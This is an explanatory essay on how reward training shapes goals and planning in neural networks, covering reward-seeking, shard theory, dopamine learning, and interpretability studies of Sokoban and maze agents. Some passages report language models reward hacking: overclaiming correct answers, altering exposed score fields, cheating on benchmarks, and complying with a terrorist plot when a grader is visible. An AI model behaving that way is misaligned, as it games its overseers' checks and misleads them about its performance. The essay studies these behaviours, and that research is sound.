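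### Goals that happened to go with reward

Ngo and colleagues consider reward-seeking a real possibility but also describe other ways a network could acquire unintended goals. Designers might make the same scoring mistake across many tasks, so that training consistently strengthens the wrong goal. Or some feature of the environment, such as the right-hand end of the corridor, might coincide with reward.

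This position is attractive because such features are usually easier to act on than reward. The coin is visible from the start of the run, while the reward comes at the end and may never appear in the observations. A feature can also coincide with reward in many environments. Keys, fuel and information are useful for many tasks, so a network might come to pursue them even where they serve no purpose.

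People who expect reward-seeking argue that varied training exposes these substitutes for reward. If the coin is sometimes on the left, always going right sometimes fails, and they argue that with enough variety everything except reward itself will fail somewhere. The training pressure against a substitute depends on how often it fails. If the coin is on the left in one run out of a hundred, always going right still averages 0.99, only 0.01 less than getting the coin every time. The variety must also be of a kind that makes the substitute fail. A thousand corridors with different wallpaper would leave the two policies tied if the coin were always on the right.

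The training score may also not show that a model has learned a shortcut. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled environments in which language models learned shortcuts, such as overclaiming that their answers were correct or altering an exposed score field. In some cases the ordinary performance score held steady or improved as the shortcut became more common.

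### Bundles of habits

A network may have no single goal. In *The shard theory of human values* (2022), Turner and Quintin Pope propose that reward builds up many separate influences on behaviour, which they call shards, each active in contexts like those where it led to reward. Some shards might involve planning, so they need not all be habits, but Turner and Pope do not expect them to form one consistent aim from the start.

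The update rule gives this view some support. It strengthens what the agent did in a particular situation, and no term in it rewards consistency between situations. A network rewarded for collecting coins in blue rooms and gems in red rooms could learn to prefer coins to gems in blue rooms and the reverse in red rooms. Redwood Research similarly allows a "motivation" to be as narrow as the rule that a closing bracket should follow an opening one in code.

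Some behaviour of language models looks like habit. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist's distinction between reflexes and goal-seeking. A model with a clickbait writing style may keep using it after the user has objected many times, much as an overtrained mouse keeps pressing a lever for a drink it no longer wants. Elaborate cheating on a test is goal-seeking, because the model works out what would succeed in that situation. Nostalgebraist suspects that reflexes carry over from graded tasks to ordinary use but that goal-seeking mostly does not.

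Astral Codex Ten also describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of the company's Claude model on the worst training environments they could find. The resulting model cheated readily on benchmarks but behaved no worse than the regular model on tasks unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot, though the experimenters could get it to comply by saying that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

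Cheating in graded settings might be a set of habits that those settings trigger. But a reward-seeker would act in much the same way, since it has nothing to gain from cheating when it isn't graded. Telling the model that the grader now penalises cheating would help to separate the two explanations, because a reward-seeker should stop cheating, while a model acting out of habit should continue.

Other results suggest that reward can strengthen something broader than responses to particular settings. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic conversations. Although these conversations made up only a small share of the training data, the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. Training on health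 conversations alone also improved results on tests of deception and reward hacking. These results are evidence against the view that each habit stays in the setting where it formed. They are weaker evidence of a goal, since a general tendency towards caution could produce many of the same improvements.

### Why traits spread

Much of this dispute is about which tendencies training amplifies, and how fast. According to Redwood Research, a pattern of thought spreads to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets the pattern selected, and patterns that were more likely to begin with have an advantage.

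*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to replace such verbal arguments with measurements. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies how common a trait is in a model's behaviour, called the trait's rate, and the training pressures that raise or lower that rate. Van der Weij and colleagues tested the framework on several training set-ups and models. The aim is to find which pressure makes an unwanted trait more common, so that developers can change that pressure instead of suppressing the trait.

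A separate framework shows what an exact account of this kind can look like. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, for a model in training:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

T is the average level of a trait, and s is its level in a particular answer. The weight ω is the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when answers with more of the trait become more likely. The last term covers changes in a given answer's trait score, and it is zero for any trait that can be judged from the text alone. If half of a model's answers agree with the user, and an update makes those answers 10 percent more likely and the rest 10 percent less likely, the covariance is 0.05 and agreement rises from 50 to 55 percent. The equation holds whether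 or not the reward was related to agreement.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model answered arithmetic questions with four options, each with another person's suggestion in the prompt, and only correct answers earned reward. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test, and the equation closely tracked the change. A model that cannot yet do the arithmetic earns more reward by copying suggestions of that accuracy than by guessing, which is right a quarter of the time. The suggestion corresponds to the right-hand end of the corridor. This result does not show whether the model followed suggestions out of habit or as a means to something.

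How fast a behaviour spreads also depends on how common it already is. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behaviour that appears in a fraction f of a model's attempts, with a mean advantage A over the other attempts, gains log-weight in proportion to f × A with each batch. A behaviour in 1 percent of attempts with an advantage of 2 gains 0.02 units, while one in 50 percent of attempts with an advantage of only 0.1 gains 0.05. The formula also quantifies Turner's point about exploration, since a behaviour that never appears gains nothing, however well it would have scored. A related equation in the same report, with its constant fitted to a single run, predicted the growth of reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

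### What more varied training should favour

Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward. Hubinger and colleagues' toy model of search offers a possible reason. With many environments, each gets too little training for the agent to learn tricks that work only there, while a general strategy improves in all of them. With few environments, the agent may learn every trick first. If it does, it earns the maximum reward everywhere, R − b falls to zero, and the general strategy stops developing.

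*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model of how reward-seeking emerges. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very unlikely and still come to dominate if training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor.

However, other skills and strategies are also useful across environments. A reader of *Physics of RL* gave arithmetic as an example. Careful reading and planning are useful across environments too, and so is trying to follow the instructions, at least when the grader scores that correctly. Varied training environments are therefore a better reason to expect general strategies than to expect reward-seeking in particular. Reward-seeking would have a special advantage mainly where graders often reward something other than the task's evident purpose.

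### What an experiment could check

If reward does not distinguish between the corridor policies, networks with different random starting parameters should not all behave alike when the coin moves, unless one policy is much easier to learn. Making the coin larger and brighter should increase the share of networks that go to it. Researchers could also put the coin on the left in 1, 5 or 20 percent of training runs to find out how large a share it takes to change what the networks pursue.

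A reward-seeking network should respond to credible information about the scoring rule, even when the new rule contradicts everything it did in training. This response should grow with longer training and be absent in networks whose observations never carried information about scoring. A network that pursues the coin should find new routes to it, but should keep pursuing it even when given information that it no longer earns reward. A network that is a bundle of habits should often fail to find new routes or respond to scoring information, and its preferences should change with details that don't affect the outcome, such as the colour of the room.

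It also matters whether training changes what a network tries to do or only how well it does it. Puria (2026) points out in *Puria's Shortform* that rewarding a behaviour can both make it more skilful and strengthen the motivation behind it. An agent that reaches more coins after training may just have become better at walking. Offering it a choice between two outcomes that are equally easy to reach would control for skill.

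Experimenters could test the prediction that variety favours general strategies by training many networks with the same total compute, spread over, say, 5, 50 or 500 environments, and counting how many do well in new environments. To find out whether those strategies include reward-seeking, the experimenters would also need tasks in which the scoring rule conflicts with the evident purpose, and the networks would need a way to know the rule.

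## The human brain as an example of a strategic network

People carry out plans that take years, and they do it with a finite network of cells. This suggests a simple argument that limited networks can learn to act strategically. It has four premises:

1. The brain is a network of limited size.
2. It receives an unbroken stream of input.
3. Reward shapes what it learns.
4. People act strategically.

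If all four claims are true, some network with the first three properties acts strategically, regardless of what training usually favours. The argument does not require artificial networks to resemble the brain in detail, so it does not depend on measured similarities between network activity and brain scans.

### Size and input

Hardly anyone doubts that people act strategically, and the human brain is limited in size. An adult brain has about 86 billion neurons in roughly 1.3 litres and runs on about 20 watts. It has no room to connect every neuron to every other, so a typical neuron connects to a few thousand. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, so a half-second decision allows only about a hundred steps in a row.

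But these limits are loose. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, roughly 35 times as many as Kimi K3 has parameters. This suggests that the human brain is poor evidence about small networks, although a connection is not equivalent to a parameter. People also use notes, maps and advice to work around these limits.

The argument also requires that artificial networks can do what biological ones do. Neurons communicate in brief pulses, and hormones change how they respond. If a computer can simulate these processes closely enough, a large enough recurrent network can too, but it might need far more units than the brain has neurons.

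The senses deliver a continuous stream of input, exact scenes almost never recur, and nothing resets the brain between tasks. The brain differs from most trained networks in that its connections keep changing throughout life.

### Dopamine and prediction error

The premise about reward is the most disputed. The main evidence for it comes from neurons in the midbrain that release dopamine. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared the activity of these neurons in macaques with temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that has also trained a program to play backgammon at master level. The algorithm stores an estimate V(s) of the reward that will follow each situation s, and corrects it at every step:

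δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, γ is a discount for delay, and α is the learning rate. The prediction error δ is positive when the outcome is better than estimated and negative when it is worse. It plays much the same role as R − b in policy-gradient training.

Suppose a bell is always followed by juice worth 1, with α at 0.1 and no discount. The first juice is unexpected, so δ is 1 and the bell's value rises from 0 to 0.1. After 20 pairings it is 0.88, and eventually it reaches 1. From then on, the juice produces no error. The bell produces an error of 1 because nothing predicted it, and leaving out the juice produces an error of −1. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55 to 80 percent of the dopamine neurons in the macaque experiments behaved like this. They fired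 more at an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted a reward, did not react to a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward did not arrive.

Experiments on an effect called blocking show that the signal can cause learning. If a rat already knows that a tone predicts food, and a light then comes on together with the tone, the rat learns little about the light. According to the formula, this is because the tone already predicts the food, so δ is zero. Dudhabhate and Costa describe how Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons, and the rats did learn about the second cue.

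Evidence from people is more limited. Sands, Batten and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of dopamine transients in human olfactory epithelium during reward learning*, measured dopamine in the noses of healthy volunteers who were learning to expect either a drink or money. As they learned, the dopamine peaks moved from the reward back to the cue that predicted it, as the formula implies. This is a correlation, however, and the nose is far from the circuits that choose actions. Results from drug experiments are less clear. *Dopamine regulates decision thresholds in human reinforcement learning in males* tested 31 men on a placebo, a drug that the body turns into dopamine, and a drug that blocks one kind of dopamine receptor. It found little credible evidence for an earlier result that people learn better from gains on the first drug than on the second, though differences in dose and design may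 explain this.

### Is the brain a reinforcement learner?

Whether the human brain is trained by reinforcement learning depends on how broadly one defines the term. In the broad sense, reinforcement learning is any process that makes actions more likely when good outcomes follow them. Even a headless cockroach can learn this way. In a well-known experiment, one leg receives a shock whenever it straightens far enough to touch salt water, while another animal's leg receives the same shocks whatever its position. The first leg later stays bent more than the second. In the narrow sense, reinforcement learning means algorithms like those used in AI research, which maximise a discounted sum of a single reward that comes from outside the learner.

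Several findings do not fit the narrow sense. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught mice that a short tone predicted sugar water. Mice given trials 60 seconds apart needed 94 trials on average to learn this, while mice given trials 600 seconds apart needed about nine, so both groups took about the same total time. With a fixed α in the formula, both groups should have needed about the same number of trials. Burke and colleagues explain their result with a model in which each reward triggers learning about what came before it.

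Dopamine signals also carry more information than a single number. Dudhabhate and Costa report that some dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of similar value, and that dopamine contributes to learning even without reward. Animals that explore freely can later use what they learned, so reward is not the brain's only training signal.

The brain can also compute a reward itself. An essay in Asterisk gives the example of young songbirds, which memorise an older bird's song and then practise it thousands of times. Their dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the memorised song. These error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate, so the rule for computing the reward depends on who the bird is with.

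The brain is therefore a reinforcement learner in the broad sense, but probably not in the narrow one. The broad sense is enough for the argument if the conclusion also uses it. The argument then shows that some process in which reward shapes a network can produce strategic behaviour, but not that a policy-gradient algorithm with one score can.

### The salt experiment

Some of what animals want does not come from rewards in their own lives. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught rats that a metal lever coming out of the wall with a sound predicted a squirt of water into the mouth. The water was about three times as salty as the sea, and the rats found it disgusting. A lever on the opposite wall predicted sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The rats nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever,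 sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt shortage. The rats had never been short of salt. When the salt lever appeared the next day, with no salt water following it, they went to it within seconds and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, which rules out general excitement as the explanation. When their salt levels had returned to normal, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever, although they had not tasted the very salty water again.

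Stored reward cannot explain why the rats approached the lever. If the salt water is worth −1 and α is 0.1, fifty pairings give the lever a value of −0.99. The injection does not change that value, because only a prediction error can. Leaving out the salt water produces a positive error, because receiving nothing is better than receiving salt water, but that error can only move the value towards zero. After one trial without salt water the value would be −0.90, and the rats had already approached the lever during that trial.

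The rats must have learned what the lever predicted as well as how unpleasant it was. Dayan and Berridge (2014) therefore argue in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that the rats used some kind of model. But the model could be very simple. One possibility they discuss, which goes back to Pavlov, is that the lever reactivates the brain's representation of a salty taste, and the state of the body determines whether that taste is attractive.

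Two other explanations adjust stored values to the body's needs without searching through future actions. In Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, a factor κ represents the current need. Where a need turns an unpleasant cue into an attractive one, the model adds ln κ to the learned value. If a salt cue has a learned value of −1.3, κ = 1 leaves it unchanged, while κ = 10 raises it to about +1.0. The brain must still apply this change only to the relevant cues. According to *Reward Bases*, it could do so by learning a separate value for each type of reward and weighting each value by the current need. Changing the weight for salt would then immediately change the value of the salt lever but not the sugar lever.

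Dopamine responses can change just as quickly. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (2024), Robke, Arbab and colleagues let rats eat their fill of a food. They found that the dopamine response to a cue for that food soon fell, without any new pairing of the two.

The salt experiment is weaker evidence of goal-directed action than Adams and Dickinson's experiment, in which rats pressed a lever less for a food they had come to dislike. In the salt experiment, only the cue had changed in value. The lever was not salty, and pressing it had never produced salt, so the rats gained nothing by gnawing at it.

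Another experiment shows how patchy this flexibility can be. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, discusses it in *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then disconnected the lever and chain and tested the rats while they were thirsty. Only rats that had previously had the sugar water and pellets while thirsty preferred the lever. The others used both equally, as though they did not know that sugar water is especially good for a thirsty rat.

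### Learning and steering

Byrnes explains both results by dividing the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem consists mainly of the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It starts out knowing little and learns a model of the world, which it uses to form plans. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Evolution has largely fixed its rules, which determine what counts as rewarding.

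The steering subsystem cannot interpret learned ideas such as "that lever means salt", so Byrnes proposes that components called Thought Assessors link it to the learning subsystem. Each learns to predict one of the steering subsystem's reactions from what the learning subsystem is currently representing. One might learn to predict the reaction to salt whenever the lever appears. The steering subsystem responds to that prediction with aversion in a well-fed rat, but an inborn rule makes it respond with attraction when the rat is salt-deprived.

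Byrnes suggests that such predictions reach the steering subsystem only when an outcome is close, which would explain the thirsty rats' behaviour. The salt water arrived the instant the lever withdrew, after eight seconds, whereas the thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. In a related experiment, rats that had learned to press a lever while hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but seldom opened the flap to the food.

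The division has some independent support. The Asterisk essay cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put many specific rules there and a more general learning system elsewhere. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. But nobody has tested the theory in detail, and Byrnes has revised parts of it. *Inner alignment in the brain*, an earlier version, separated the neocortex from everything beneath it, and Byrnes later marked its account of how the two parts communicate as wrong.

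### Does the comparison survive?

If training corresponds to evolution, the score is reproductive success and the trained network is the whole brain. In this version, a network's goals can differ greatly from its score. Rats want salt when they need it, but they have no concept of reproductive success. If training instead corresponds to learning within a lifetime, the steering subsystem takes the place of the reward function that a designer writes. A salt-deprived rat then has an inborn rule that it did not learn from reward. A network that starts from random parameters has no such rule unless its designers build it in.

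A defender of this example can answer that the genome is too small to encode a brain that already knows how to strategise. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each carrying 2 bits. The total of 6 billion bits is less than one bit for every ten neurons, far too little to list the brain's 100 trillion connections individually. Growth rules can produce a great deal of structure from a short description, but nobody is born knowing how to play chess or run a business, so learning must supply much of what people use to plan.

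Animals also differ from a network trained on one fixed score in having many objectives. *The Transmitter*'s "NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency" suggests that the hardest part of understanding agency may be how competing objectives work together to produce behaviour. A hungry mouse near a cat has to weigh food against safety, and food matters less as it eats. This difference is not a barrier in principle, because designers can give a network several scores, or include its current needs among its observations and make the reward depend on them.

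Differences in body and development are harder to dismiss. A child spends years moving about, handling things and being corrected by adults, and much of human strategy depends on language and on methods that earlier generations worked out. A network trained only on mazes gets none of this. Defenders can reply that simulated bodies, teachers and human text could fill the gap. They may be right, but they would be conceding that a stream of input and a reward may not be enough by themselves.

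These differences do not weaken the argument that strategic networks are possible, but they matter when someone uses the brain to predict what a particular kind of training will produce.

### Planning with a small brain

The human brain has 86 billion neurons, so it cannot show how small a strategic network can be. Rats pass revaluation tests with about 200 million neurons. The Transmitter counts even the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, as purposeful because it follows chemical gradients. But a fixed rule, such as turning more often when the scent weakens, could produce that behaviour.

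Some species of jumping spider hunt other spiders and take long detours to reach them. In 2016 Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson tested 15 such species. Each spider started on top of a tower, from which it could see two boxes, only one of which contained prey. The boxes were too far away to reach by leaping, and water surrounded the platform under the tower, so the only dry way to the prey was along one of two roundabout walkways. Once the spider had climbed down, it could no longer see the prey, and sometimes it had to pass the start of the wrong walkway to get to the right one. All 15 species chose the right walkway significantly more often than the wrong one.

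This is good evidence that the spiders chose a route before setting off and remembered something about it, but weaker evidence that they planned. A spider could trace the walkway back from the prey with its eyes, note where it begins, and go there. It would only have to remember one place, and would not have to imagine the journey. A harder test would be to change the walkways after the spider had seen them, and let it see the change but not the prey.

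Estimates of the number of neurons in a jumping spider's brain range from about 100,000 to 600,000. Even at the higher figure, the human brain has over 100,000 times as many. But neuron counts are a poor way to compare brains with artificial networks. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and some 50 million connections, and if spiders have similar numbers of connections per neuron, their brains have far more connections than the 1.29 million parameters of the Sokoban network. The experiment also does not show that the spiders learned from reward to take detours, since most of the ability may have evolved.

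### From one example to a probability

The existence of strategic people is weak evidence about how often strategic networks arise. Only creatures that can reason can ask the question, so they will always find at least one strategic species, their own, even if almost every other planet with life has none. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this problem in a 2012 paper on using human evolution to judge how hard it is to build AI.

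If spiders can plan, the evolution of planning is slightly less likely to have been a fluke. Their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, probably when both had simple nervous systems, so planning would probably have evolved more than once. Human existence also does not depend on whether spiders can plan. The two cases are not fully independent, though, since the common ancestor probably already had neurons and some ability to learn.

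Even if planning evolved often, we would only know how likely it is to arise through evolution followed by a lifetime of learning, in bodies with many needs. A network that starts from random parameters and trains on a single score might be more or less likely to develop it.

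## Planning and goals inside small networks trained on reward

A network that starts from random parameters and is trained to maximise a single score can learn to plan. The best-studied example is a Sokoban-playing network with 1.29 million parameters. Researchers can read every parameter and activation while it plays, change some of them, and see how its play changes.

### An agent that behaves as if it plans

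Mistakes in Sokoban can be permanent because the player cannot pull a box out of a corner. Whether the first push is good may depend on moves dozens of steps later.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained agents on up to 900,000 Sokoban levels, each with four boxes and four targets. An agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. Earlier researchers had often built planning into such agents, for example by giving them a simulator of the game or a network shaped like a search tree. Guez and colleagues built the network only from general-purpose parts and gave the agent no explicit model of the game.

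The design that did best in most of their tests is a recurrent network with three layers. Each layer's memory includes 32 maps of the board, called channels, with one number for each square. A layer updates the number at a square mainly by combining the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours, using the same parameters everywhere on the board. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, which makes nine rounds of computation. Each run through the layers is called a tick. The network's memory carries over to the next move.

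After a billion steps of training, this agent solved 99 percent of a set of levels it had never seen. It had trained on boards with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5 percent on boards with seven. When Guez and colleagues made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5 percent more levels of medium difficulty, even though the board did not change while it waited.

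A stored reaction to the board would not improve with more time, so the network was probably working something out. But these results came only from watching the agent play, and a network that applied rules of thumb repeatedly, each round building on the last, might also do better with more rounds.

### Reading the plan with probes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside an agent of the same design. Since the network's memory has a place for every square, they guessed that it would store a plan as two maps of directions. One would hold the direction in which a box will next leave each square, or "never" if no box will. The other would hold the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square.

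To test this, they let the trained agent play 3,000 levels and recorded what happened on every square. They then trained probes to predict those events from the state of the network's memory before they happened. The smallest probes read only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square. With 160 parameters each, they were far too simple to solve a level themselves.

Bush and colleagues tested the probes on 1,000 further levels. They gave each possible answer (four directions and "never") an F1 score, which combines the share of the probe's predictions that were right with the share of actual cases it found, and has a maximum of 1. Averaged over the five answers, probes on the network's best layer scored 0.93 for box pushes and 0.86 for the agent's own moves. Comparison probes that read the same square of the visible board scored 0.25 and 0.23. When both kinds of probe could also read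 the eight neighbouring squares, the comparison probes scored 0.52 for box pushes and the probes on the network's memory scored 0.95.

Bush and colleagues also used probes to test whether the network stored its plan as a list of actions, with one entry for each of the next ten steps. Even probes that read a whole layer at once predicted these entries only a little better than probes that read the board. This counts against a list and suggests that the plan takes the form of a map, from which the agent works out each move as it goes along.

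### Watching the plan form

Bush and colleagues read the map after every tick to follow a plan as it developed. Routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, until the pieces meet. This resembles parallel bidirectional search, which is efficient where it can be used. Most planning agents with an explicit model search only forward.

In one level, the network's first plan was to push a box down a short corridor towards a nearby target. The box would have blocked the corridor, and the agent could not have got behind it to push it the rest of the way. Over the next few ticks, the network replaced this plan with a longer route that worked. In other levels, it changed which box would go to which target. It also found new routes when the experimenters added or removed walls mid-level. The network passed part of the test for goal-directedness because its behaviour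 changed when the available routes changed, without further training.

However, Bush and colleagues built many of these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, so the examples do not show how often the network corrects a bad plan. They took a broader measurement on 1,000 levels in which the agent had to stand still for five steps before moving. Over the 15 extra ticks, the decoded plan became a better prediction of what the agent later did. In snapshots from the first 50 million steps of training, the agent began to benefit from standing still at about the time when probes could read its plans reliably.

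### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also intervened on the network's memory. They took the 32 weights that a probe used to detect, for example, that a box would leave a square to the right, and added them to the memory at a chosen square.

The experimenters did this in hand-made levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They wrote "never" along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one, and counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In 200 levels the agent chose between routes for itself, and in another 200 it chose between routes for a box. They made each set by rotating and reflecting 25 original levels. As a control, they repeated everything with vectors from random probes, scaled to a similar size.

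| Layer | Agent took the long route | With random vectors | Box took the long route | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is causal evidence that the agent acts on its maps. Results varied widely between random vectors, so the advantage is least certain for boxes in the first layer, where it is smallest.

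Levels with two obvious routes are also an easy case. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the 1.29-million-parameter network and ran a similar test on standard hard levels. Their probe for box directions predicted over 90 percent of box moves 50 steps in advance, with an F1 score of 0.86. Using the probe to change the direction of a push worked in 49 percent of cases on average. Many of the failures were pushes that would have trapped a box. The success rate rose to 82.5 percent when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked.

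Taufeeque and colleagues also found that some probes decoded information that had little influence on behaviour. A probe for which box the agent would push next had an F1 score of 0.74, but changing that information altered the agent's behaviour in only 5.5 percent of cases. A probe for the agent's direction scored 0.72, and changing that information altered behaviour in 7 percent of cases. From decoding alone, all of these would have looked like parts of a plan.

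When the experimenters forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. An agent that only carried out a stored sequence of moves would not have recovered this way.

### Walking in circles to gain time

The agent can't skip a turn, and every step in this version of the game lowers its reward by 0.1. Even so, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these circles on medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five steps. They suspected that training had favoured circling because it gives the network more time to compute before an irreversible push.

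Several results support this. On hard levels, the F1 score of the decoded plan averaged 51 percent when a circle began, compared with 68 percent at similar moments without one. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during circles and 0.60 points per step at other times. Making the agent stand still for the first six steps removed about 75 percent of the early circles. When the experimenters replaced each circle with an equal number of idle steps, the agent then made the same moves as it had after the circle for at least 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels.

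Six idle steps at the start also raised the success rate by 4.7 percent, much as Guez and colleagues had found. In the levels that the agent solved only with this extra time, it otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. An early push earns a quick reward of 1 but can block the other boxes and so prevent the agent from earning the reward of 10.

Taufeeque and colleagues then trained new networks that could choose to stand still, and varied the penalty for doing so. The smaller the penalty, the more often the networks stood still instead of circling, while the total time they spent on both stayed roughly constant. Each network trained for 800 million steps with its own penalty, so this was not a revaluation test. The result shows that training favours extra computing time, but not that a trained network weighs the penalty for taking it, since a habit of circling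 whenever the plan is weak would produce the same behaviour.

### How the network searches

A plan may come from a search among alternatives or from rules that build a single route. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues thought, with low confidence, that the network did not search. They found no sign that it estimated the value of competing plans, and the extra time it needed for a level did not match how much work a standard search program did.

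In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the plan to particular parameters and found more evidence of search. They no longer needed probes, because many channels were maps of future moves. For example, a high number at a square in one channel means that a box there will go right. They identified 59 of the network's 96 channels as holding parts of routes. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier moments reduced the success rate by 57.6 percent. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, while erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced it by 41.3 percent.

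The process works roughly as follows:

1. The network marks squares next to boxes and targets as possible beginnings and ends of routes.
2. At every update, its parameters copy a mark to the next square in the same direction. They can also start a turn, but more weakly, so routes go straight on where possible.
3. Walls produce negative numbers. These spread back along a route that has hit a wall and erase its last stretch, so another route can grow.
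4. Where two routes for a box compete, each suppresses the other, and the one with the stronger signal survives.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested some of these steps by intervening on the network. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared at first and one soon vanished. When they cut the connections between the two directions, both routes remained. In another test, they turned the negative numbers at obstacles positive. This prevented a route from being erased in 85 percent of cases for channels that hold plans more than about ten steps ahead.

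The copying rule encodes which square a push leads to, so it amounts to part of a model of the game. The network therefore learned something like a model, though its designers had not provided one. It also holds alternatives at once and chooses between them, which the 2024 experiments had not shown.

But the network favours routes that connect quickly, rather than those that would bring the most reward. Taufeeque and colleagues loaded two unfinished routes into its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to complete. The network chose the longer one, although every step reduces the reward. It normally takes short routes because they connect first, so the preference it learned from reward training usually leads to the same choices as a preference for routes that lose little reward.

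On this basis, Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a real example of the learned optimizers that Hubinger and colleagues warned about in 2019. It searches, and its standard for choosing differs slightly from the reward. However, this standard seems to lie in the connections that make routes grow and compete, so it is hard to identify a separate objective that could be swapped for another. Some of the network's behaviour remains unexplained, such as when it switches between boxes and why moving the agent one square sometimes changes the plan needlessly.

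### Boards larger than any in training

The network trained only on boards of 10 × 10 squares, including the outer walls, and the part that turns its memory into a move accepts no other size. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that part with simple probes. The probes chose the same move as the original part 77.9 percent of the time on medium levels, but they let the rest of the network run on boards of any size. On a public collection of levels, the modified network solved 221 of 486 that were no larger than the training boards, and 64 of 484 that were larger in both directions. The largest had three to four times the area and number of boxes of the training boards.

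The network failed on some long but simple levels. On boards where a box has to follow a zigzag corridor, it succeeded up to 15 × 15 squares and failed on everything larger, no matter how long it stood still first. According to the 2025 analysis, this happens because the signal that extends a route fades with distance. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the parameters that update the memory by 1.2, the network solved zigzags of up to 25 × 25 squares and a more complicated level of 40 × 40. Larger multipliers could make the plan unstable and leave it stuck on a wrong route.

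This transfer to new boards fits the compression argument, because a table of stored answers could not have produced it. But the transfer is also partly due to the network's design, which applies the same parameters to every square.

### A network that sometimes wants the cheese

Sokoban reveals little about a network's goals because every level has the same one. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network in a maze, where two possible goals can conflict. Other researchers had trained the 3.5-million-parameter network to find cheese that was always within the 5 × 5 squares in the maze's top right-hand corner. As with the coin at the right-hand end of the corridor, the reward did not distinguish between going to the cheese and going to the corner.

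When the cheese is not in the corner, the network goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the network had to choose between the two. They could predict its choice correctly 82.4 percent of the time from three distances: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, and the straight-line and path distances from the fork to the cheese. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 percent of the time. The network was more likely to choose cheese that was close in a straight line, even after accounting for path length.

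Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. This matches shard theory, which co-author Alex Turner had helped propose. Straight-line distance to the cheese doesn't affect how much the cheese is worth or how long it takes to reach, so its influence on the network looks more like an attraction to visible cheese than a weighing of outcomes.

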